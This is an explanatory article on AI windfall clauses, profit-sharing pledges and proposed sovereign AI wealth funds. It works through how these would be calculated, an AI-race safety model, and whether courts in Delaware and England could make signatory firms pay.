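# Windfall clauses, profit-sharing pledges and sovereign AI wealth funds: how they work and who could enforce them

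## What are these proposals, and what would make one of them enforceable?

Windfall clauses, profit-sharing pledges and sovereign AI wealth funds would pass part of the profits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to people who own no share of the companies earning them. A windfall clause is a contract that a firm signs before any extreme profit is in sight, committing it to give away a rising share of such a profit. A pledge is a public statement by a company or its founders that they intend to give. A sovereign AI wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies on behalf of a country's citizens, modelled on the funds in which Norway and Alaska invest oil money.

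Under all of these proposals, if AI makes a few companies or one country extremely rich, the party that has to pay will have grown much stronger since it made its promise. It may be dominant, meaning too strong for the courts, voters, rivals or governments that would normally enforce its obligations.

### The three arrangements

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, contains the fullest design for a windfall clause. A shorter conference paper with the same title (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defined a windfall as profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The 2020 report suggests a threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018,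 made about 0.06% of GWP that year. A firm that agrees to the clause, called a signatory, owes an amount set by the windfall function, a formula based on its profits as a share of GWP. It pays this money to a distributor, a body that spends it or shares it out. The distributor is also the other party to the contract, so it can sue if the signatory does not pay.

Pledges are older and looser. The Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates launched with Warren Buffett, is a nonbinding commitment by billionaires to give away more than half of their wealth. The Founders Pledge binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Companies make pledges too. When Google filed to go public in 2004, it said it intended to give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year.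 Because "pledge" can mean either a bare statement or a signed obligation, the word alone is little help in judging whether anyone could enforce a given pledge.

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns and runs for its citizens or its budget. Governments usually fill these funds with income from natural resources or with currency reserves. Some funds save for later generations, as Norway's does, and Alaska's also pays a citizen dividend, a regular payment to every resident. The government could buy shares for an AI fund, companies could donate them, or a legislature could impose a share levy, a tax that companies pay in their own stock instead of cash. The shares might be nonvoting, giving the fund a claim on profits but no say in how the company is run. The newsletter writer Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are very different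 from the industries behind the usual funds. Norway and Alaska had legal rights over their oil before anyone pumped it, whereas the American government starts with no such right to the stock of an AI company.

### How the idea developed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested a windfall clause in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A firm's profits would go to its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would be divided evenly among all of humanity. He extended the idea to states, so that if one country's output passed some very high fraction of the world's, say 90%, everyone would share the excess. He cautioned that the guarantee has value only to the extent that people can trust the commitments.

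OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried a similar idea in 2019, before the full Oxford report by O'Keefe and colleagues came out in January 2020. When it opened itself to outside investors, it capped the returns of first-round investors at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the business. It gave up the cap in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

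The American fund proposals now under discussion date from 2026. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, one of several ideas the company called "intentionally early and exploratory". On June 5 Deutscher (2026) reported that the US government might take stakes in major AI companies. On June 18 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% share levy (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later Moon (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that each leading AI company donate 5% of its equity to the US government. In October Cameron was still writing about the AI wealth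 fund as an idea under discussion.

### Why people want them

The usual argument for these proposals is that when software takes over people's work, less of a company's income goes to wages and more to its shareholders, and share ownership is already concentrated. AI may also favour very large firms, because what a system learns from one kind of data can help with related tasks, which gives firms that do many of them an advantage. OpenAI's policy paper, quoted by The Decoder, acknowledges the danger of gains concentrating in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". If labour loses its value while machines create more, most people will need another source of income, and Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* concludes that ownership has to be shared more widely.

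Economists disagree about whether wages will fall and by how much. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their proposal so that firms can sign without settling that question, because a signatory owes little or nothing if no windfall arrives. But signatories could also owe little or nothing if AI pushes down wages across an economy while a dozen firms split the profits and none of them comes near 1% of gross world product.

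Countries without AI companies perhaps have the most to lose, because selling cheap labour has been a route out of poverty and automation may close it. A tax on AI profits would mostly benefit citizens of the state that collects it, whereas a windfall clause could send money anywhere. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has proposed a fund in which everyone on earth would hold a share.

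Another argument for sharing profits is compensation. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points out that AI systems draw their value partly from training data that people produced over centuries. The paper separates sharing profits from sharing decisions. This distinction matters because a person can receive a yearly payment from an AI company without having any say in what it builds.

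### Four kinds of claim

A claim on AI gains can rest on a statement of intent, a contract, ownership already transferred, or a law. Whether each is enforceable depends on who can compel payment, how they can do so, and whether those means still work when the payer is more powerful than they are.

Nobody can compel payment on a bare statement of intent. The payer keeps its word because otherwise staff would leave, customers would object and politicians would take notice. This can be enough, as Google's gift suggests. The Oxford report gives the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made enormous profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The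 governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The company made its offer to a government that could have taken much more, and without that threat a company has much less reason to be generous.

With a contract, the distributor can go to court, and a court can order payment and seize assets if the firm refuses. That is a large improvement as long as courts can enforce their orders. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that any firm rich enough to owe serious money would also be among the most powerful actors anywhere. They say it might outmatch any legal challenge, find a loophole nobody foresaw, or bribe and threaten lawmakers, judges and witnesses. Their proposed remedies, which they do not claim would be sufficient, include choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's lawyers, and giving the distributor access to any AI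 that would give the firm an advantage in litigation.

Once shares have been transferred, the burden of action shifts from the fund to the company. A fund that already holds 5% of a company does not have to wait for it to honour a promise to hand over stock, and can sell some of the shares early and put the money where the company has no control over it. To deprive the fund of what it holds, the company would have to do something fairly visible, such as issuing new shares to dilute the fund's stake or moving the profitable business elsewhere. It could also pay no dividends, and a fund with nonvoting shares could not vote against that. The fund's remedies against any of these moves come from company law, so they again depend on the courts.

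A law has the strongest means of enforcement, because tax authorities can audit, fine and seize assets without the payer's consent. But a legislature can repeal the law, and a very rich firm can spend heavily on lobbying for that. The Oxford report cites this as a reason to bind firms early, since taxing a windfall after the fact means fighting a company that already has the money. Foreigners also have no vote in electing the legislature that decides.

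### The commitment problem

Contracts, share registers and tax laws all depend on a state that is able and willing to use force against the payer. When that condition fails, political economists describe a commitment problem, in which others do not believe a weak party's promise because that party could break it after becoming strong.

"Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?", a 2003 paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, sets out the political form of the problem. The Coase theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining is free of cost, two parties will agree on whatever produces the largest total gain and then divide it between them. Applied to politics, it implies that a ruling group will accept a useful reform that would reduce its power in return for a payment out of the proceeds. Acemoglu argues that the two sides can fail to strike this deal, even when both see that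 it would make them better off, because nobody can enforce it. The state enforces deals between private parties, but no higher authority can enforce a deal against whoever controls the state. Rulers therefore cannot bind their own future conduct, and if they give up power, they cannot bind their successors to keep paying them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public can either restrict an AI firm, which gives each side 15, or let it expand, which earns the firm 100. The firm offers to hand over 40 of the 100 afterwards, which would leave both sides better off, with 60 for the firm and 40 for the public. Once it has expanded, however, the firm can refuse to pay, and the public must then sue for the 40 plus 20 in penalties.

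- If the public has a 90% chance of collecting, refusal costs the firm 54 on average (0.9 × 60). Paying costs 40, so it pays.
- If expansion has made the firm so strong that the chance is 10%, refusal costs it 6 on average. It refuses, and the public can expect only 6.

The public foresees the 10% case and restricts the firm because it prefers the 15 it gets that way. Together they get 30 instead of a possible 100. The promise holds only while the chance of collecting is above two in three, the point at which 60 times that chance equals the 40 owed. The firm also loses, getting 15 instead of the 60 it would have kept had its promise been believable. A firm that expects to become powerful can therefore have a selfish reason to make its promise binding while someone can still enforce it.

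That reason depends on the public's power to say no. A firm that can expand without anyone's permission gets its 100 either way, so any promise it makes is for goodwill.

In the laboratory experiment behind *The Political Coase Theorem*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, giving players more ways to commit themselves led to better results for the group, even when only some players had them and even when using them shifted power. This supports the value of commitment devices, but because no player could become more powerful than the experimenter, it doesn't show that such a device would still bind a payer that had become dominant.

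A pledge is harder to enforce when the firm's profits rise quickly. Theorists have used the same logic to explain coups, civil wars and wars between states. In their models, no peaceful division lasts if power shifts fast enough, because the rising side will always want to reopen it. If a firm's profits climb over twenty years, a distributor has time to collect small sums, test the contract in court and repair it, but it has very little time if the same climb takes two years.

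### A dominant firm and a dominant state

The payer could be dominant in two different situations. In the first, a working state still has power over the firm. The firm may have better lawyers than the tax office and more money than any political party, but the state can use its police, freeze bank accounts and revoke licences. Other states where the firm sells its services or keeps its machines can do the same. The firm's strength lowers the chance of collecting, and the design problem is to keep that chance high enough. The danger is that the firm gains influence over the people who would enforce the debt.

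No higher authority can compel a dominant state. Its own citizens may still have elections, a constitution and independent judges, which can restrain the government as long as the officials who command force obey them. People abroad have at most a treaty that no court could enforce. Bostrom's proposal that a country hand over any output above 90% of the world's total has this problem, because the other countries would together have only a tenth of world output to use as leverage.

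A contract with a private firm has the same problem, because the firm's home government could forbid payments abroad or nationalise the company. O'Keefe and colleagues expected that seizing a firm committed to global profit-sharing would anger other countries. It probably would, but whether that would deter the government depends on what those countries could still do to it.

A share levy that gives a government half the shares in its country's AI companies can change who has to pay. It leaves less of the profit in private hands, and it makes the state, which was supposed to enforce payment, the largest party with something to pay out.

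## How does a windfall clause set what a firm owes, and why would a firm sign?

A windfall clause charges a firm in brackets, like an income tax, but the brackets grow with the world economy. Under the function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched in 2020, a signatory owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%. Profit here means income before income tax, added up across the parent company and its subsidiaries, so a firm cannot reduce what it owes by booking the money in an affiliate. They offered these numbers as a proof of concept and said the ideal function might differ greatly.

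### What a firm would owe

The main example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product (GWP) is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). In this example, 0.1% of GWP is $268 billion and 1% is $2.68 trillion.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate | Firm's profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
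| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion |

The firm's top rate is 20%, but it pays just under 10% of its total profit because the rates are marginal, meaning each applies only to the profit inside its own bracket. If a firm crossing the 1% line instead owed 20% of all its profit, then at $2.68 trillion of profit, one more dollar would raise its bill from $24 billion to $536 billion. The firm would have a strong incentive to stay under the line, for example by buying equipment it did not need. With marginal rates, it owes only 20 cents of the extra dollar, so it is always better off earning more.

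O'Keefe and colleagues call this aim incentive alignment and list five others. Outsiders should be able to check the amount owed easily, so the function uses financial statements and a GWP estimate from a designated body such as the World Bank. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks extraordinary today might be modest in a much richer world. It should also be large enough to make a difference to the problems that motivate the clause, but not so large that signatories lose out to competitors that haven't signed.

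The remaining aim is for firms to start paying small amounts well before any windfall, which is the purpose of the 1% bracket. A typical Fortune 500 company already gives away about that share of its profits. The payments would get the firm used to complying and give the distributor practice while little money is at stake. If the firm later tried to escape the clause, they would also be evidence that it had meant to be bound. But a firm may be less willing to sign something that costs it money early.

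When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached the 1% bracket. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would now be in it too. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter ending on October 25, which would be $261 billion over four such quarters. If GWP is about $120 trillion, the first $120 billion of profit is exempt and Nvidia would owe 1% of the other $141 billion, or about $1.4 billion a year. Adding $10 trillion to GWP would lower the bill by only $100 million.

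But net income is profit after tax, and the clause counts profit before tax. Operating income is closer to that measure, and AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter. On that basis, Nvidia would owe about $1.9 billion a year, under a tenth of the $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders in that one quarter.

The 20% bracket would begin at $1.2 trillion, about four times Nvidia's current annualized profit. O'Keefe and colleagues described profits on that scale as difficult to imagine. Nvidia's profit roughly doubled in the past year, and two more doublings would bring it to about $1.2 trillion.

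### Other triggers and other ways to pay

A windfall clause could also use a trigger other than profit. O'Keefe and colleagues think market value, the total price of a firm's shares, looks especially promising because managers cannot push it down without upsetting shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. They also suggest asking less of firms that are more likely to earn a windfall, since the same promise costs those firms more. This might persuade the most likely winners to sign, but it would collect less from the firms that would have the most to give.

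A signatory could also pay in shares. Once its profits or market value passed a set level, it would issue new stock to a nonprofit, reducing existing shareholders' portion of all later profits. Alternatively, the nonprofit could hold contingent convertible bonds from the start and convert them into shares only if the windfall came. It would then have a financial instrument before the firm became powerful, although it would still need the firm to honour the conversion. Another variant caps the total profit each share can pay its owner and gives away the rest, much like OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns.

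None of these versions settles how the clause should fit with taxes. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the clause applies to pre-tax profit and that American companies can normally deduct donations only up to 10% of their income. If a government taxed extreme AI profits at 60%, a firm in the clause's top bracket could owe $1.10 on each additional dollar of profit. Larks would apply the clause to after-tax profit instead. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest letting a suitable tax replace the clause, with an independent global body deciding which taxes qualify. They don't want a badly designed national tax to displace a working global clause, but they admit that this distinction would be very hard to write into the contract.

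### Who would receive the money

One of the three possible distributors O'Keefe and colleagues sketch is a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, in which experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to whatever improves welfare most per dollar. Most of its design is meant to keep governments and firms from capturing it. Managers would live in different countries, could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries, and might vote anonymously. The fund's charter could also let an outside party sue managers who neglect its purpose. That idea comes from the legal writer Geoffrey Manne, who noted that usually only state attorneys general can bring such suits and that they have little incentive to do so.

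A Windfall Trust would instead make every living person an equal beneficiary. Divided among ten billion people, the $488.12 billion in the 2060 example comes to about $49 each per year, which would matter a great deal to a very poor household but very little to a rich one. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that all the money should be paid out as cash, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, appear to do more good per dollar. But a trust has an enforcement advantage, because its beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account under ordinary trust law. The money could also be split among trusts in different countries, with a rule that cuts off funding to any trust a government seizes.

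The AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would oversee it together. Firms might like this option best, since it would advertise the benefits of AI and could involve their own staff. They would also help oversee the fund they pay into.

In *Windfall Trust*, a recorded Foresight Institute talk, Anna Yelizarova presents a later project to build the trust by working out its legal form, governance and methods of distribution. The trust's assets would belong to all of humanity, but it would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, creating an income floor that rises over time.

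### What signing would cost, and what it would bring

One reason to sign is that a promise to pay in an unlikely and distant event costs little today. O'Keefe and colleagues give their imaginary firm a 1% chance, as of 2019, of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onward. They discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly what it costs internet software firms to raise money. The payments would be worth $64.9 billion today if they were certain, and $649 million at a 1% chance. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year.

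The calculation multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the standard way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1. The standard method gives about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's gift, which a large technology company could still afford. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the windfall is remote. If the payments began ten years after signing instead of 41, a 1% chance of owing them would cost about $20.7 billion, and a 10% chance would cost $207 billion.

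O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this and call the project time-sensitive. They also note that managers have a duty to shareholders, so a firm should be less willing to sign the more likely it is to earn a windfall. The firms easiest to persuade are therefore the least likely to owe any money.

In return, the firm would get goodwill years before any large payment fell due. Many AI researchers care about how their employers behave, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A single contract clause probably wouldn't lower wages that much, especially one that may never cost the firm anything.

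Political risk is probably the better argument for signing. If AI put large numbers of people out of work while a few firms became enormously rich, governments would come under heavy pressure to tax or seize those firms' assets. A signatory could point out that it was already sharing its profits, including with people in the foreign countries where it operates. But signing might backfire by suggesting to politicians that the firm expects to become a giant.

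In a comment on O'Keefe's *FHI Report* (2020), the forum post that announced the proposal, Larks noted that the report seemed to promise firms lower taxes while also denying that the clause would replace taxation. O'Keefe answered that the clause cannot legally stop a government from taxing a windfall but does make such a tax less likely. To the extent that he is right, some of the money the clause raises would otherwise have gone to the public as tax.

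### Could a clause make the race to build AI safer?

A firm might also sign because the clause would make its rivals less reckless. Bova, Müller and Harack explored this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) by adding a clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 mathematical model of an AI race.

In the model, each firm has a capability, meaning how fast it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that no disaster follows. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. How much the loser gets from that victory depends on a parameter called enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, losing to a rival is half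 as bad as a disaster, so the loser gets 0.5.

In an example with two firms, enmity is 0.5 and both firms know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its safety to just below *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up, while accepting defeat is worth 0.5*s*. It accepts defeat only if *s* is 0.4 or lower, so the leader picks 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

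Now let the winner give away a fixed share of the prize. Firms may like the causes that receive the money more or less, and Bova and colleagues measure this with a donation enmity, which is 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Suppose it is 0.2 for both firms and the pledge is half the prize. A safe victory is now worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9 to the winner and (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.65 to the loser. The gap between winning and losing has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, so the runner-up has less reason to gamble and the leader can afford to be more careful. The same formulas give these results for other pledges:

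| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 56% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.87 |

The leader gains from giving away more because the added safety is worth more to it than the money. But the 10% row resembles the 2020 function, which takes just under a tenth of a $5 trillion profit, and a clause of that size would hardly change the race. The large improvements require pledges well above what O'Keefe and colleagues proposed for any profit they considered plausible.

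Bova and colleagues suppose that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a firm never has to give up profits while its rivals keep theirs. In their standard case, two firms sign before either knows who is ahead. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is about 23%. If donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4, both firms would gain by pledging the entire prize, which eliminates the danger. This limit rises when the race is more dangerous, which happens when there are more firms or when they are more closely matched or more hostile to each other. With enough competitors, firms would sign even if they liked the chosen causes less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues advise policymakers against making a race more dangerous to collect signatures.

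They also conclude that firms would rarely want to leave the clause as they learned more about one another. This is the weakest part of their argument. A firm whose lead is at least as large as the enmity is already fully safe, so the clause only costs it money. Bova and colleagues include this case in their analysis, and it comes up about 56% of the time in their standard two-firm race. More than half of all leaders, the firms most likely to win, would therefore prefer no clause once they knew their position.

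The payoffs also rest on the assumption that the winner pays, so the commitment problem remains. Bova and colleagues reply that firms have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit, but the winner no longer has that incentive by the time it owes the money.

Several other assumptions favor the result: there is one winner, no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and a disaster hurts every firm equally. If several winners shared the market, firms would already have less to fear from losing, so a clause would make less difference.

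### Whose money is it to give?

Larks mainly objects that the clause could increase the rewards of winning for the people in the race. Shareholders own a company's profits, and many of them hold their shares through index funds and pensions. If the chief executive decides where the donations go, the clause transfers control of a huge sum from those shareholders to one person. Ben West, a commenter, gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a company. Without a clause, the executive has 10% of the profits to spend. If the company donates half its profits, the executive has 5% to spend personally and another 50% to direct to charity. Many executives with strong political interests might prefer that, and a rival who detests their politics would try even harder to beat them.

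Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and loser have the same opinion of the donations, so their model does not cover this objection, but its formulas are easy to adapt. In the example of the two firms above, with half the prize pledged, the winner might value donations as highly as its own profits while the loser considers them 80% as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety would then fall from 0.40 without a clause to 0.31 with one, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 69%. So the clause can make the race safer or more dangerous depending on who chooses the causes.

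One commenter replied that all three distributors in the 2020 report are outside the firm's control. Larks answered that the essay was about what a clause would look like in practice. Larks said that no firm was known to have set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that management would have a large say in the makeup of any trust it did set up. Asked whether board supervision would help, Larks expected boards to stop gross abuses but otherwise leave the choice of causes to management, since many technology founders control their boards.

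The essay's remedy is for firms to fix the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. Equal cash payments to everyone, one of the options Larks lists, would closely resemble the Windfall Trust. The essay seems right, and that makes the choice of distributor much more important than the brackets. A distributor that the firm appoints is also unlikely to sue it.

### Investors who prefer firms that have not signed

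Even with a perfectly independent distributor, signing the clause would make it harder to raise capital, because investors choosing between two similar AI companies would favour the one that had not promised away part of its profits. In another of the 2020 comments, Larks took a project that returns 20% before tax and subtracted 25% of that return for corporate tax and 50% for the clause. This left a return of 5%, too low to attract investors. The 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of GWP. In the 20% bracket the return would be 11%, still a serious handicap against a rival that had not signed and could offer 15%.

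O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying the distributor in shares and selling new investors preferred stock with a superior claim on the windfall. Larks, who had spent five years as an equity analyst, said this would not help much. A firm that owes cash can issue shares to raise it, and a firm that owes shares can use cash to buy back the same number, so the form of payment makes little difference to investors. A superior claim mainly protects them in a bankruptcy, when the firm would owe nothing under the clause.

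Exempting all shares issued after signing would protect new investors but create a large loophole. A start-up could sign while its founders owned everything, sell new, exempt shares until the original ones made up only 1% of the company, and then buy those back. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage some innovation but judged that its benefits probably outweighed this. He thought the best structure was probably to issue a special class of very low-ranking shares at signing, when they are worth almost nothing, and hold them in trust. This would also record the distributor's claim in the share register before the firm became powerful.

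The handicap would disappear if every competitor signed, as Bova and colleagues require. But competitors would have to agree to do so together, and O'Keefe warned of antitrust problems when a commenter proposed a clause that firms would adopt only if others did too, partly to compensate one another's shareholders.

### Has anyone signed?

No AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. In May 2020, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a major AI company would do so by 2025. Their final forecast was a 1% chance, and the question closed in February 2025 with the answer no.

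The $649 million estimate was for a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall four decades away. A company in Nvidia's position, whose profits would reach the 20% bracket if they doubled twice, would have to expect to owe far more.

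## Would a court make a signatory pay?

No court has ruled on a windfall clause, because no AI company is known to have signed one. Lawyers must predict the outcome of a case from rulings on corporate gifts, promises to charities, and company sales in which the buyer owes part of the price only if the business does well. Based on those rulings, a Delaware court would probably order a signatory to pay once its accounts showed a windfall. The distributor would be much less likely to win if the signatory moved its AI out of reach before the profits appeared.

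### Whether the directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware law because more large American companies are incorporated there than in any other state. Delaware companies may give to charity, but directors must use that power in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to directors who had no personal stake in a decision and were not grossly negligent in making it. The benefit to the company can be intangible or uncertain, so directors may cite goodwill.

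A gift must also be "reasonable". As a guide, Delaware judges use the federal tax rule that lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one Delaware case on this point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, which concerned a company's gifts to a museum. The parties disagreed about whether the gifts were 7% of the company's net income or 15% to 17%. The court found them reasonable without deciding who was right, so it is unclear whether 17% is acceptable.

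Under the 2020 windfall function, the firm earning $5 trillion in 2060 would owe just under 10% of its profit, so even a payment that large would fall within the guide. The payment would exceed 17% of profit only if the firm earned more than about 6% of gross world product (GWP).

O'Keefe and colleagues argue instead that a court should judge the cost as it stood at signing. The business judgment rule exists partly to protect directors from hindsight. At signing, the cost is the eventual bill multiplied by the small chance of owing it. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005, the year investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. When he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, they were worth over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were probably reasonable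 when Facebook issued them.

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post in Bridge's series on the clause outside the United States, reports Peter Wills's objection to the comparison with executive stock options. Options give an executive a reason to make the company more valuable, but a promise to give to charity does not. Directors who sign a windfall clause therefore have to justify it by other benefits, such as easier recruitment and lower political risk.

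The argument from timing also works only for firms that sign early. At a 10% annual discount rate, a 10% chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting ten years after signing, would cost about $207 billion today. A company with Nvidia's operating income, about $310 billion a year, could deduct roughly $31 billion in donations annually. Its directors would have trouble persuading a judge that goodwill was worth $207 billion, more than six times that deduction.

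The requirement that directors have no personal stake gives shareholders less protection than it seems to. Delaware courts have held that a manager who works for a nonprofit is not independent of its major donors. But they have not objected when executives steer company money to charities they favour or whose boards they sit on. A court would therefore be unlikely to stop a windfall clause from mostly benefiting a firm's management, the outcome Larks fears in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*.

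English directors have even more freedom. Judges ask whether the directors honestly believed a decision would promote the company's success, and intervene only if no reasonable director could have thought so. English law also appears to set no limit on how much a company can donate. O'Keefe and colleagues also looked briefly at China, where company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", but nobody can enforce that article.

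### Whether the promise binds the firm

Courts in England and America generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, known as consideration. A distributor could provide consideration by agreeing to run charitable programmes or to publicise the firm's generosity.

Even without consideration, American courts can enforce a promise under promissory estoppel if the person who made it should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and breaking it would be unjust. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, treats a pledge to a charity as binding without proof that the charity relied on it. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate owes the rest. California and New York, however, require the charity to have acted on the promise.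 O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor, or persuading other firms to sign, would meet this requirement.

English law reaches a similar result on different grounds. Promissory estoppel is only a defence in England, so a distributor could not sue on it. But English courts enforce a deed, a formal signed document, even if the promisor got nothing for it. They also accept almost anything as consideration, including three used chocolate wrappers in a 1959 case against Nestlé. Bridge recommends both a deed and consideration, because judges will not order a firm to carry out a deed for which the other side gave nothing.

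Publicity would be a risky form of consideration in Britain. If AI firms advertised that they had signed and urged rivals to follow, the competition regulator might decide that they were coordinating their business conduct. The clause would then be void, and the firms could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Bridge thinks this is unlikely, but points out that a firm with a windfall might welcome such a decision, since a fine could cost less than paying the distributor every year. The risk is a problem for Bova and colleagues' plan to make the AI race safer, which needs every competitor to sign.

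### Whether shareholders could stop the payments later

Once a windfall arrives, a shareholder might ask a court to stop the company from paying. To get a permanent injunction in Delaware, the shareholder would have to prove the underlying claim, show that money could not make up for the harm, and persuade the judge that fairness favours stopping the payment. The loss would be purely financial, which would normally defeat the request, but Delaware judges seem to treat any threatened breach of directors' duties as harm that money cannot repair.

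The court would then decide the dispute on fairness, where the distributor has a strong position. Judges rarely take away the contract rights of an innocent outsider. In 2012, shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its merger with Kinder Morgan, whose terms barred El Paso from looking for a better offer. They asked the court to let El Paso look anyway, while holding Kinder Morgan to the merger if no better offer came. The judge thought that the shareholders would probably win the underlying argument and that they faced irreparable harm, but he refused because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to those terms.

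O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss an exception, the *Revlon* case, in which the cosmetics company tried to fend off a hostile takeover by giving a friendly bidder the right to buy valuable assets. The court blocked the sale even though the friendly bidder had a contract, apparently because that bidder had helped to design the deal to shut out its rival. A distributor that the firm's executives had set up and staffed would look less innocent than Kinder Morgan did. A distributor's independence from the firm would therefore help in court as well as in deciding how to spend the money.

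Shareholders would also face a deadline, because Delaware courts usually allow three years from the wrongful act to sue over a breach of directors' duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract to charter ships for ten years, arguing that the company repeated the wrong each time it carried out the contract. The court held that any wrong had occurred when the company signed. If the same reasoning applied to a windfall clause, shareholders would have three years from signing to challenge it, and that period would probably end long before any large payment fell due.

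But shareholders could stop the payments without going to court. A commenter on Bridge's first post pointed out that they could replace the board with directors willing to break the agreement. The distributor would then have to sue the firm when it was richer than ever.

### Ways around the clause

Instead of refusing to pay, a firm could try to move its profits to where the clause doesn't apply. Moving them to a subsidiary would not work, because the clause counts the whole group's profits. But the clause does not cover a separate company that the same shareholders own directly. Bridge describes how a signatory could transfer the rights in its AI to such a company, then license them back at a price that wipes out its own profit. The distributor would have to argue that the firm had acted in bad faith, or that the transfer was a fraudulent conveyance, meaning one intended to cheat creditors.

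A company might also try to pay its shareholders first and leave nothing for the distributor. But it can lawfully pay dividends only from its surplus, and it should subtract what it owes under the clause when calculating that surplus. Larger dividends also would not reduce the amount owed, because the clause applies to profit before dividends. A commenter on Bridge's post suggested that the company might instead buy assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge replied that hardly any shareholder owns assets worth the sums involved, so a court would easily see the bad faith.

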